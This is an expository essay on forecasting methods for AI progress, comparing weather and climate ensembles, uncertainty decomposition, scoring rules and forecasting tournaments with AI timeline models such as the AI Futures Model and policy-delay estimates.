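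## What would ensembles add to AI forecasting?

The table of takeover chances shows the chance calculated from each of five pairs of guesses. Meteorologists would call this a very small *ensemble*, a set of forecasts made with different starting points, parameters, models or assumptions. Each forecast is a *member*. Weather services have run ensembles every day since the early 1990s, because a single best forecast doesn't show how much the answer depends on things the forecaster doesn't know. People who forecast AI have started to use ensembles too, with fewer models and much less practice.

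### Four things to vary

Palmer's 2006 chapter gives three reasons why forecasts are uncertain: imperfect knowledge of the starting state, imperfect models, and outside influences such as emissions. Because a model can have the wrong constants or the wrong equations, an ensemble has four things to vary.

| What differs between members | What the spread shows | Equivalent in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | How much errors in today's data matter | Estimates of current training compute or time horizons |
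| Parameters | How much poorly known constants matter | The yearly gain from better algorithms |
| Model | How much the choice of equations matters | Constant or shrinking doubling times |
| Forcing scenario | How much outside influences matter | Investment, export rules, a legal pause |

Palmer explains the first kind with Lorenz's three equations and the example of a builder who wants to lay concrete. One lobe of the attractor stands for frost, which would ruin the concrete, and the other for mild weather. From some starting points, every member of the ensemble ends in frost. From others, the members split so evenly that nobody can say which will happen. In a third case, the average of the members points to mild weather but frost is still possible, so a builder who hears only the average may lay concrete that the frost ruins.

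If waiting costs C and a frost would cost L, the builder should go ahead only when the chance of frost is below C/L. If waiting costs $1,000 and ruined concrete would cost $20,000, the limit is 5%. The forecaster doesn't know these costs, so Palmer recommends publishing the whole range of probabilities and leaving the decision to the builder.

Weather services choose the members of an ensemble carefully. The models of the time described the atmosphere with about ten million numbers, too many to vary one by one, and most changes to them would have had little effect. The European weather centre in Reading therefore picked the small changes that would grow fastest. Palmer adds that random changes based on known measurement errors would understate the uncertainty, since some errors have never been measured.

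The same reasoning applies to AI. The equation for AI-driven research was far more sensitive to the exponent p than to the starting level, so an ensemble that varied only the starting level would be nearly useless, even though its forecasts would look very precise.

Varying an ensemble's parameters can't reveal a mistake in the equations that all its members share. Suppose a model's time horizon is 12 hours, the first doubling takes 3.6 months, and nobody knows what horizon some milestone requires, so a forecaster tries every level from 2,000 hours to 2 million. If all doublings take equally long, the milestone is between 27 and 62 months away. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, it is between 19 and 30 months away. A forecaster who built the second assumption into every member would get the narrower range, and could easily mistake its narrowness for a sign of good knowledge.

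Climate scientists introduce further uncertainty when they turn a global projection into a local one, a step called downscaling. *Uncertainties in climate change projections, from the global to the regional scale* (Giorgi, 2010) counts this step as a separate source of error. AI forecasters take a similar step when they use the world's total computing power to forecast what one company or country will have.

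### How the balance changes with lead time

*The Potential to Narrow Uncertainty in Regional Climate Predictions* (Hawkins and Sutton, 2009) measured how much three sources contribute to uncertainty about future temperatures. It used 15 climate models, each run under three emission scenarios, and fitted a smooth curve to each of the 45 predictions. Deviations from the curves are *internal variability*, the climate's own fluctuations. Differences between models under the same scenario are *model uncertainty*, and differences between the scenario averages are *scenario uncertainty*.

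For example, suppose two models project warming of 2 °C and 3 °C under low emissions, and 3 °C and 5 °C under high emissions. The variance between models is 0.25 in the first scenario and 1 in the second, or 0.625 on average. The scenario averages are 2.5 °C and 4 °C, which gives a variance of 0.56. If internal variability has a standard deviation of 0.1 °C, it adds 0.01. Differences between models account for 52% of the total variance, differences between scenarios for 47%, and internal variability for 1%.

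In the real data, internal variability causes 40–60% of the uncertainty about the next decade in most regions. By the fourth decade, differences between models are the largest source almost everywhere. By the ninth, the emission scenario is the largest source over much of the globe, though differences between models still matter more near the poles.

Internal variability stays about the same size over time, while the uncertainty from models and scenarios grows. The models diverge because they respond differently to greenhouse gases. The scenarios diverge because next year's carbon dioxide level is much easier to predict than the level in 50 years, which depends on economic and technological change (RealClimate, 2009). Differences in carbon dioxide take a long time to affect temperatures, so the three scenarios, which started in 2000, gave nearly identical predictions until about 2025.

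Total uncertainty is smallest relative to the expected warming about 40 years ahead for the globe and 65 years ahead for the British Isles. In earlier decades there is less warming to distinguish from the fluctuations, and in later decades the scenarios diverge. A planner may therefore get a more useful forecast for the 2040s than for the 2010s.

Dividing the uncertainty by source also shows which research would reduce it. Hawkins and Sutton estimate that removing a fifth of the internal variability, by starting the models from better ocean data, would cut uncertainty about the next decade by 8–12%. For the fourth decade, better models would help more. Climate science can't reduce scenario uncertainty, because it comes from what people will do.

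These shares apply only to temperature. Hawkins and Sutton repeated the analysis for rainfall in *The potential to narrow uncertainty in projections of regional precipitation change* (2011) and found that internal variability was the largest source of uncertainty in the early decades. The temperature estimates are probably too low, because the 15 models were just those with available data and left out some processes, including feedbacks between warming and the carbon cycle.

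### The same division for AI

An AI forecast can be divided in the same way. Take the effective compute of all the AI chips sold in a year, and suppose that it has three sources of uncertainty:

- Chance events each year shift its logarithm by a typical 0.3, as in the earlier example of technology costs. After t years this adds a variance of 0.09t.
- Algorithms improve between threefold and sixfold a year, with this range covering one standard deviation on either side of its middle. Because the error repeats every year, it adds 0.12t².
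- Spending on chips either keeps growing 1.8-fold a year or stops growing, with equal probability. The difference appears only after two years, since companies have already committed the money for sites under construction. It adds 0.086(t − 2)².

| Years ahead | Chance events | Algorithms | Spending | Typical error, as a factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 57% | 0% | 1.6 |
| 2 | 27% | 73% | 0% | 2.3 |
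| 5 | 11% | 71% | 18% | 7.8 |
| 10 | 5% | 65% | 30% | 73 |

Much as with temperature, chance events matter most at the start and spending decisions matter later, but the shift happens over years instead of decades.

 

The exact shares depend on the chosen ranges. A wider range of spending scenarios, for example, would raise the share in the fourth column.

Hawkins and Sutton assume that their three sources of uncertainty do not affect one another. That is harder to defend for AI, since a slump in spending would also slow the improvement of algorithms. Very fast progress could also lead governments to intervene, so the forcing would depend on how fast AI advances.

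There is also model uncertainty about how effective compute translates into abilities. Genewein and colleagues describe two possibilities. If each equal gain in ability requires multiplying effective compute by the same factor, exponential growth in compute produces only steady progress. If ability is proportional to effective compute, it grows exponentially too. When effective compute grows tenfold a year for five years, ability rises by five equal steps under the first model and 100,000-fold under the second. Varying the parameters of one model would not reveal the other possibility.

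### What AI forecasters already run

Most existing ensembles vary the parameters of a single model. Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff model, which Sarma and colleagues describe, varies how easily AI can replace human researchers, how fast hardware gets cheaper and how fast training becomes more efficient. The period between AI that slightly speeds up research and AI that replaces researchers lasts a few years rather than decades over a wide range of the model's settings. Epoch AI's GATE model links investment in AI to automation and economic growth, and lets users change its assumptions online.

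An ensemble of this kind is only as reliable as the ranges its builder chooses. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra's *Biological Anchors* model, which compares the computing power available for AI with estimates of what the human brain uses, put the median date for AGI at around 2050. According to Sarma and colleagues, later analyses that used newer trends in such models gave dates around 2030. They add that estimates of the brain's computing power differ by orders of magnitude, so the model may do little to change the minds of people who start with different estimates.

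The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicts when AI will fully automate coding (the "Automated Coder" milestone) and when it will become far better than people at nearly everything. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues estimated the requirements for the Automated Coder from time horizons, from how much AI speeds up programmers, and from AI companies' revenue. Each forecaster then weighted the three methods differently. The methods led to similar dates, which the group found somewhat encouraging. But all three feed into the same model, so they could agree even if the rest of the model were wrong.

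The forecasters' final dates, which assume development as fast as is technically feasible, show why a whole distribution is more useful than a median:

| Chance that the Automated Coder has arrived | Kokotajlo | Halstead | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | January 2027 | January 2027 | June 2027 |
| 50% | November 2027 | January 2029 | January 2030 |
| 90% | April 2030 | January 2050 | October 2070 |

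If a precaution costs a tenth of the loss it would prevent, a government following the builder's rule should have it in place once the chance reaches 10%. The three forecasters' dates for reaching that threshold differ by only five months. If the precaution costs half the loss, the threshold is 50%, and their dates differ by more than two years. The group has since moved its dates earlier, but the same calculation works with any set of forecasts.

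A panel of forecasters is also an ensemble, with each person as a member. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2025 panel in which a quarter of the experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040 and another quarter gave it only 30%. OpenAI's agents settled the Navier–Stokes problem the following year. The panel showed how much the experts disagreed, but not whether they disagreed about computing power, algorithms or what such a proof requires. In another tournament, experts and experienced forecasters still disagreed substantially about the risks of AI even after months of structured debate.

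Wargames vary people's decisions. In exercises that RAND ran in 2024, participants' policy recommendations depended heavily on how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had. Playing the same game many times with different people could show which outcomes depend on who is in charge. It would take a lot of games, though, because an outcome with a 5% chance of occurring in each game has a 54% chance of never occurring in twelve.

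Some groups also publish sets of scenarios. The European think tank CFG began its set by listing 25 parameters that could shape the course of AI, and compared this step to how climate researchers build emission pathways. Climate researchers then run those pathways through many models, but there is no comparable collection of models for the AI scenarios.

### Several models, one set of inputs

The 45 predictions that Hawkins and Sutton analysed came from the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project, in which research centres around the world run their own models on the same emission scenarios. Different inputs therefore can't explain why two models disagree.

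Epidemiologists set up something similar within weeks of the first COVID-19 lockdowns. From April 2020, the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected weekly forecasts from dozens of teams, in the same format and for the same places and dates, and combined them into a single forecast. In a related project, the COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, several teams projected the epidemic's course from shared assumptions about matters such as vaccination.

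AI forecasting has no comparable ensembles. Sarma and colleagues find few independent models and few people building them, and say that outside researchers have not systematically tried to reproduce the results or find coding errors. They recommend building competing models with different structures and keeping a shared record of each model's assumptions.

An AI hub could start with four models and three paths for spending and policy, such as continued growth, a slump and a legal limit on training compute. The organisers would fix the paths and the starting figures. Each model's team would then submit probabilities for the same quantities at the same dates, perhaps the leading score on Epoch AI's capability scale and the computing power sold per quarter. The twelve resulting forecasts would be enough for a first version of Hawkins and Sutton's division of uncertainty. The hub could also score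 the teams together.

Running the models would cost little, since most AI forecasting models need far less computing than a climate model. It would be harder to find independent teams and to get good starting figures from companies that keep them secret. Sarma and colleagues also concede that if AGI comes within a few years, much of what they recommend would come too late to help.

### The comparison of 10 November 2026

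The closest thing so far to a multi-model forecast of AI came from a single group. Five days after METR published its estimate of how much faster Anthropic was progressing, Lifland and colleagues posted a comparison of several simple extrapolations with their main model. They worked quickly and warned that the post might contain modelling errors.

They first converted METR's doubling, about 80% of which METR attributed to AI, into a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone. (On a logarithmic scale, 80% of a doubling is 2^0.8, or 1.74.) They stressed that this is a much larger change than making employees 1.7 times as productive. In the model of research labour and compute described earlier, making progress 1.7 times as fast on the same chips would take 2.6 times as much labour.

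They then forecast when a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive.

| Method | What it uses | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, filtered | Runs in which AI's speed-up is 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |
| Research taste | The recent rate at which AI has become better at choosing experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Speed-up per unit of capability | The growing effect on research of each point on a capability scale | July or December 2027 |
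| Davidson's toy model | Software improving itself without more chips | During 2027 |
| Automation levels | The share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Labour speed-up | How much faster staff say AI makes them | Mid-2028 |

The table gives two dates where a method depends on a further assumption. The third method gives December if staff reports of past speed-ups were accurate, and July if AI made no real difference until a year ago.

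The central dates lie within about a year and a half of one another. This narrow range covers only the middle of each forecast, and several of the methods rely on data from Anthropic, so they could share its errors. The methods' known weaknesses also bias the dates in different directions. The extrapolations of automation levels and labour leave out the extra speed that further automation would bring, so their dates are too late if that feedback is strong. Staff may exaggerate how much AI helps them, which would make the labour date too early.

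The most informative result concerned the main model. Its most aggressive version, with Kokotajlo's settings, had assigned such a speed-up a probability of less than 4%. The December 2025 version had put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model, largely because it predicted smaller speed-ups before then. That change may have been a mistake. The group looked for the cause of the error but reached no firm conclusion.

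A 4% event does happen one time in 25, so the surprise doesn't prove the model wrong. But suppose someone had been 80% confident in it, with the other 20% on a rival that gave such a speed-up a 40% chance. After the observation, confidence in the model should fall to

(0.8 × 0.04) / (0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.4) = 29%.

This assumes METR's estimate is accurate. If the true speed-up was near the low end of METR's range, the model did much better than it seems.

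### How filtering works

Lifland and colleagues produced the first row of the table by selecting the runs that matched METR's estimate, without changing the model's equations or parameter ranges. Fewer than 4% of the runs in Kokotajlo's version would have reached 1.7. The new forecast therefore comes from runs that used to be at the edge of the ensemble, where unusual settings coincide. By September 2026, AI in the typical selected run was already as good as a median researcher at choosing experiments.

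When the group also required runs to match a second observation, a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the predicted dates moved later. In most runs that reach 1.7 in November, the speed-up grows faster than it would from 1.2 in May, and these runs also reach the milestone sooner.

Keeping some runs and discarding the rest treats the observation as exact. A gentler method gives each member a weight that depends on how far its prediction x is from the observation y:

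weight ∝ exp(−(x − y)² / 2s²)

Here s is the typical error of the observation. Suppose three members start with equal weights and predict speed-ups of 1.1, 1.3 and 1.7, and the observed value is 1.7.

| Predicted speed-up | Weight before | Weight after, if s = 0.2 | Weight after, if s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 33% | 1% | 22% |
| 1.3 | 33% | 12% | 33% |
| 1.7 | 33% | 87% | 45% |

With the smaller error, the third member gets nearly all the weight, but with the larger one it gets less than half. If the members forecast a milestone for 2032, 2029 and 2027 respectively, the weighted average is about three months later than the third member's date in the first case and almost two years later in the second.

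The larger error fits METR's estimate better. METR's range for the total speed-up is 1.3 to 3. If AI caused 80% of the speed-up at both ends, its contribution would be between 1.2 and 2.4. The error is about 0.36 if that range is a 90% interval, and about 0.6 if it is one standard deviation either way. The 80% is itself a guess, which makes the error larger still. METR also says that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, so outsiders can't narrow the error.

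Weighting also can't fix an ensemble that has no good members. Suppose the three members had predicted 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3. With an error of 0.2, the last would get 71% of the weight even though it missed by twice the typical error, because the weights always add up to 100%, however badly the members did. A forecaster who filters an ensemble should therefore report how likely the observation was under the unfiltered ensemble, as the AI Futures Project did.

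Hawkins and Sutton also weighted their climate models, giving less weight to those that simulated too much or too little warming by 2000. This made little difference because the observed warming, about 0.25 °C, was close to the models' average of 0.22 °C and well inside their spread. In the AI Futures Model, the observation was far out in the tail, so the filter determined most of the answer.

Even an ensemble member that matches every observation so far may go wrong later. For example, no filter based on the first two years could separate the runs of the feedback equation that had different ceilings.

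### Runs with and without a policy

Governments and companies often care less about the date of an event than about how far a policy would move it. To estimate this with an ensemble, a forecaster can run every member twice, with the same parameters and the same chance events, but include the policy in only one run. The difference between the two dates is the policy's effect in that member.

Pairing matters because a policy's effect may be tiny compared with the spread of dates. If the dates in an ensemble have a standard deviation of one year, the average of 1,000 runs with the policy and the average of 1,000 unrelated runs without it would typically differ by 16 days through chance. If a forecaster instead pairs the runs, and the policy's effect varies by about five days from member to member, the error in the average effect is about four hours.

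This matters for one recent estimate because the estimate is so small. At the end of November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out several measures to slow AI development, including a six-week delay to the company's next pretraining run, the long first stage of training. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days in the AI Futures Project's modelling, and thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Other research continues during the delay, so the company can improve its algorithms in time for the run.

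The group estimated much larger effects for waiting periods, during which a company may not use a finished model for AI research. Amodei committed Anthropic to trying a 14-day wait and proposed one required by law of perhaps 60 to 90 days.

| Waiting period | Delay to a Superhuman AI Researcher | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days, kept up throughout | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
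| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

The waiting period applies to each new model, so the total delay grows with the number of AI generations a milestone requires. The estimate for the longer period is generous, since it assumes that the period starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. The group wants a much longer slowdown under an international agreement. Because these modest figures support its case, other modellers should check them.

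Medians can also hide variation. The median delay can be two to three days even if many ensemble members show no delay and a few show delays of several weeks, for instance those in which progress depends heavily on larger pretraining runs. Someone who wants to know whether the delay might be long enough to be useful would need to see how often the longer delays occur.

Pairing cancels errors that shift both runs equally. If the model puts every milestone a year too early, with or without the policy, the estimated delay can still be right. Pairing doesn't cancel errors in how the model responds to the policy. If the model underestimates how much research depends on new pretraining runs, it will underestimate the policy's effect in every pair, and adding members won't help. A second group with a different model could find such an error by running the same policy on the same inputs.

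## How could anyone tell whether an AI forecast is any good?

When a second model shows that two groups of forecasters disagree, only outcomes can show which group is right. A weather service that gives a daily chance of rain for 100 towns collects 36,500 outcomes a year, and people can check its forecasts against them without understanding its equations. Nobody has a similar record of checked forecasts for human-level AI.

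### How weather forecasts earn trust

Meteorologists often grade probability forecasts with the *Brier score*, which Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed in 1950. For each forecast, they take the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if it rained, 0 if it stayed dry) and square it. The score is the average of these squares, so 0 is perfect.

| Day | Stated chance of rain | Outcome | Squared error |
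|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 80% | rain | 0.04 |
| Tuesday | 60% | dry | 0.36 |
| Wednesday | 30% | dry | 0.09 |
| Thursday | 10% | dry | 0.01 |

The forecaster's average score is 0.125. That means little on its own, because everyone scores well on easy days. Someone who knew only that it rains on a quarter of days, and always forecast a 25% chance of rain, would have scored 0.1875, so the forecaster did a third better.

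If the true chance of rain is p and a forecaster states q, the expected score is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The second term is zero when the forecaster states the true chance, so nobody gains by exaggerating. The first term remains no matter how good the forecaster is.

Forecasters also check their *calibration*, which is how closely their stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain on each of 1,000 days, it should rain on about 270 to 330 of them. Over ten such days, anywhere from one to six wet days would be unsurprising, so a short record can hide serious faults.

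An ensemble's spread should also match its errors. If its members typically differ from their average by 1 °C, that average should typically miss the real temperature by about 1 °C too. If it typically misses by 2 °C, the ensemble is overconfident. Another test is to sort nine members from coldest to warmest, which leaves ten slots where the real temperature can fall. It should fall in each slot equally often, so it should be in one of the two end slots, outside the ensemble's range, on 20% of days. A single surprise, like the outcome to which the AI Futures Model had given less than a 4% chance, can't show whether an ensemble is too narrow.

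### Why this fails for one-off events

Suppose one forecaster gives an 80% chance that human-level AI will arrive before 2030, and another gives 20%. If it arrives in 2029, the first gets a Brier score of 0.04 and the second 0.64, where lower is better. But a forecaster who chose between 80% and 20% by tossing a coin could also have scored 0.04.

People may not agree on whether a forecast event has happened. In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, Sempere cites a colleague who knows of at least five definitions of human-level AGI. For other questions, such as whether AI will permanently disempower humanity, the answer comes too late for anyone to use it.

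The worse forecaster can also score better for a long time if nothing happens. Sempere gives the example of a catastrophe with a 2% chance each year. Someone who always says 0% gets a perfect score every year without a catastrophe and stays slightly ahead of someone who correctly says 2%. If the catastrophe first comes in the fiftieth year, the forecaster who said 2% takes the lead only then, with a total squared error of 0.98 compared with 1.

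Short-range questions can partly make up for this. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions on four forecasting platforms. The forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

Skill at short range may not carry over to long range. Sempere notes that in the psychologist Philip Tetlock's early research, experts' accuracy fell towards chance about five years out. A later study of slow-changing features of world politics found a Brier score of 0.07 at 25 years, where 0 is perfect. That score alone doesn't show skill, because someone who always said 8% about events that happen 8% of the time would also score about 0.07.

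### What the tournaments found

The largest test of forecasts about AI alongside other dangers was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. It brought together 169 people, some of them experts and others *superforecasters*, who have excellent records on short-range questions. They answered 172 questions and tried to persuade one another. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions with known outcomes. Four of them concerned results on AI tests:

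| Outcome | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress, and the superforecasters were further off. Better language models improved all four results, so the outcomes were not independent, and the table is closer to one large miss than to four. If they had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would have implied about a 3 in 100,000 chance of all four happening.

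The forecasters underestimated some technologies but were too optimistic about hydrogen made with renewable electricity. They expected it to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and it cost $7.50. Over all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups failed to beat a rule that extended the current trend, or even one that predicted no change. The median of everyone's forecasts was substantially more accurate, but it still didn't clearly beat the trend rule.

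The groups also disagreed about the distant future. The median expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' short-range accuracy and their views on long-term risks. The resolved questions therefore give little reason to prefer either number, even though the experts did better on the questions about AI tests.

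Forecasters made a similar error in an earlier contest. In August 2021, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt arranged for professional forecasters to predict progress on four benchmarks. They expected the best score on MATH to rise from 7% to about 13% by June 2022, but it reached 50%. They expected 57% on MMLU, and the best score was 68%. Progress was slower than they expected on a test of resistance to deliberately misleading images.

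The institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which questions the same people repeatedly. In August and September 2025, 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public answered LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. That is equivalent to a constant chance of about 6% a year. AI settled the Navier–Stokes problem about a year after the survey. Even in the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters put the chance for that year at only 5%, according to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026).

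The panel's benchmark forecasts have also been too low, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Answers to vague questions can also be misreported. The institute asked panel members what share of the panel would later judge that each of several scenarios had come true. It first reported the answers as if they were the scenarios' probabilities, and revised *Introducing LEAP* after readers objected.

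Some forecasts of AI progress have been fairly accurate rather than too slow. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a one-year survey whose median forecasts were about right on most benchmarks, though 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviews 352 AI researchers' 2016 predictions of when AI would reach 32 milestones, and judges their overall expectations "just right".

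Famous predictions tend to err the other way, by expecting too much too soon. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026), an unsigned website that tracks public claims, had settled five by September 2026. Four had missed for this reason, including one that AI would make radiologists obsolete and one that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site picks claims for their prominence, so they are not a fair sample. They also concern jobs and general intelligence, whereas the tournament misses mostly concern test scores. Because the errors run in both directions, a forecaster who adjusted every AI date the same way would make some forecasts worse.

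### Forecasts of the past

A *hindcast* runs a model on the data available at some past date and compares the results with what happened next. Farmer and Lafond's tests on 53 technologies were hindcasts, and so was Epoch AI's check of its capability trend from September 2024. A hindcast can be checked immediately, but the person who builds the model usually knows what happened. If someone tries 30 worthless versions of a model, and each has an independent 5% chance of fitting the past by luck, there is a 79% chance that at least one will fit.

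Hindsight gives AI forecasters an even greater advantage. A language model may have read about the outcome in training, or may find it through a search engine that returns pages written after the event. *AI forecasting in 2026* argues against trusting papers that claim AI matches the best human forecasters on already resolved questions, partly because many of those papers admit to such leaks.

Forecasts published in advance and not revised afterwards make a better test. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Zeke Hausfather and colleagues, 2020) examined 17 global temperature projections published between 1970 and 2007. Ten agreed with the warming that followed. Many of the misses came from wrong assumptions about emissions, which climate models take as inputs.

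Hausfather and colleagues separated the two kinds of error by comparing how much warming each model produced per unit of forcing. Suppose a model projected 1.5 °C of warming from 3 units of forcing, but the world received 2 units and warmed by 1 °C. The projection was 50% too high, but both figures give 0.5 °C per unit, so the error came only from the input. On this test, 14 of the 17 projections agreed with observations. James Hansen's main scenario from 1988, the best-known case, warmed about 50% too fast, largely because it included too much methane and too much of the refrigerant gases that governments later restricted.

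The same split applies to the MATH benchmark. When Dan Hendrycks and colleagues introduced it in 2021, they calculated that a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters to score 40% if existing trends continued. The following year, Google's Minerva scored 50% with 5.4 × 10¹¹ parameters, only about three times as many as GPT-3. On the old trend, a tenfold increase in size added roughly one and a half percentage points, so a threefold increase would have added less than one. Steinhardt's forecasters were 38 points too low, and unexpected model size explains almost none of that error.

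Google had trained Minerva further on mathematical text and let it write out its working. Having the model answer each problem many times and taking the most common answer raised its score from 34% to 50%. Hendrycks and colleagues had said that progress would probably need new methods, so their conditional forecast was reasonable, but its condition, that trends would continue, had failed by the middle of 2022.

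Forecasters have made mistakes about inputs too. The 2022 tournament asked about hardware prices, spending and algorithmic efficiency, and *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares its forecasts with the values in Cotra's 2020 model. *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model* predicted that both would be wrong about spending on the largest training runs, and that the tournament's forecasters would be much further off. A model with good inputs can still give the wrong date. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors* calls the premises of Cotra's model impressively correct and its conclusion twenty years too late. Climate modellers have mostly understood how the climate responds to inputs better than the inputs themselves, but in AI forecasting the response has been at least as large a source of error as the inputs.

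### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems can now answer thousands of short-range questions cheaply, which gives researchers far more results to score. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, regularly compares a team of the ten best bots, programs that mostly run on language models, with a team of ten professional human forecasters. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the humans did better.

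| Season | Bot team's average score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

In spring 2026, the human and bot teams forecast the same 99 questions, and Metaculus hid the humans' forecasts from the bots. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the difference between the teams was too small to rule out chance, and that it was even smaller in the summer. Nine of the ten professionals beat every individual bot in the spring, but only four did in the summer. De Neufville (2026), who works with a company that makes one of the bots, notes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that bots held five of the top ten places, including first, in another Metaculus competition in August.

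On a second test, ForecastBench, several AI systems became statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in July 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The institute's earlier *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* had extrapolated that parity would come in November 2026, with a 95% interval from January 2026 to November 2027. That forecast of AI progress was fairly good, though the date it gave was slightly too late.

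Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores on ForecastBench date from 2024. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, but the objection is sound, and the institute acknowledges that its adjustment for the gap becomes less reliable over time. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) raises another problem, which is that ForecastBench gives entrants the current market price on questions taken from prediction markets. By August, 442 entrants had scored worse than that price, and none had clearly beaten it. An AI could therefore have ranked well on these questions by staying close to the price. The Metaculus results are better evidence of parity, because humans and AIs answered the same questions at the same time.

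Matching human forecasters on such questions doesn't yet make AI systems good judges of AI's future. The best AI forecasters gave the same 5% chance for a Millennium Prize problem as the best humans. AI systems have also done worse on conditional forecasts than on ordinary ones. Alexander describes the institute's plan to study this with *Freeciv*, a strategy game about building civilisations. Researchers can load a saved game, change one thing and replay it many times to get a distribution of outcomes, which they can't observe in real history.

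It is also unclear how far AI can surpass people. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* discusses Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan's prediction that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events. They argue that most of the remaining error is irreducible, meaning that the p(1 − p) term in the Brier score formula already accounts for nearly all of it. Their prediction is wrong if AI scores keep improving well past the human level on the same questions.

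### When agreement misleads

Astral Codex Ten reports that two AI systems put the chance that colds in the United States would halve by 2040 at 7% and 8.8%, while a human superforecaster put it at 5–10%. These forecasts might agree because they are right, or because all three forecasters relied on the same published research about vaccines and air cleaning.

Climate scientists know this problem well. Research centres borrow code from one another and use similar formulas for clouds, so their models share mistakes. Christopher Pennell and Thomas Reichler estimated in 2011 that 24 climate models contained about as much independent information as eight. By the same arithmetic as for AI companies' spending, n forecasts whose errors have a correlation of r are worth only

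n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent forecasts. A thousand copies of one AI forecaster, with a correlation of 0.9, are worth about 1.1 independent forecasters. Running more copies removes some random variation between answers but leaves whatever the model misunderstands.

A large group can also contain many poor forecasters. Wilson found that in the summer tournament, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.1 against the professionals, far worse than the ten best. Metaculus saw a similar pattern in the spring and suggested combining strong bots that complement one another. One bot's maker had already done something similar by adding xAI's Grok, because its errors were less correlated with those of the other models.

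People who forecast AI share data and social circles, so their agreement can also be misleading. But Sarma and colleagues also find that people with similar training who work in the same organisations and see the same data often reach very different conclusions. Disagreement in such a group is useful information. Murphy and colleagues found that about half the variation in their panel's forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and half from differences between experts. The whole panel's spread is therefore about 1.4 times that of a typical member, so someone who consults only one expert will probably hear a range that is too narrow.

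### The hawkmoth argument

Even a well-chosen set of independent starting points can produce bad probabilities if the model's equations are slightly wrong. The philosopher Roman Frigg, the statistician Leonard Smith and their colleagues call this the *hawkmoth effect*, by analogy with the butterfly effect.

Frigg, Seamus Bradley, Hailiang Du and Smith (2014), in *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, use a pond of fish as their example. The model predicts next year's population, as a share of the maximum, from this year's share x:

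y = 4x(1 − x)

In one version of the example, the true population next year is y − 0.02y(1 − y), which is always within 0.005 of the model's one-year prediction.

Suppose the present fish population is within 0.0001 of 0.3, and a forecaster runs the model from many starting points in that range. After eight years, every run gives a population between 0.42 and 0.48. The true rule, run from the same starting points, gives populations between 0.32 and 0.37. The forecaster would have given the actual result no chance, and more runs or a more exact count of the fish would not have helped. Frigg and colleagues conclude that someone who offered bets at the model's odds could go bankrupt.

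Eric Winsberg, William Goodwin and other philosophers replied that an example with one simple equation doesn't show how common or how severe the effect is in climate models. They also argued that how much the effect matters depends on what the model is for. The pond example supports this second reply and shows that Lorenz's distinction also applies to errors in the equations. The population's long-run average is 0.5 under the model and about 0.4975 under the true rule, so the small error that ruined the eight-year forecast hardly affects the average.

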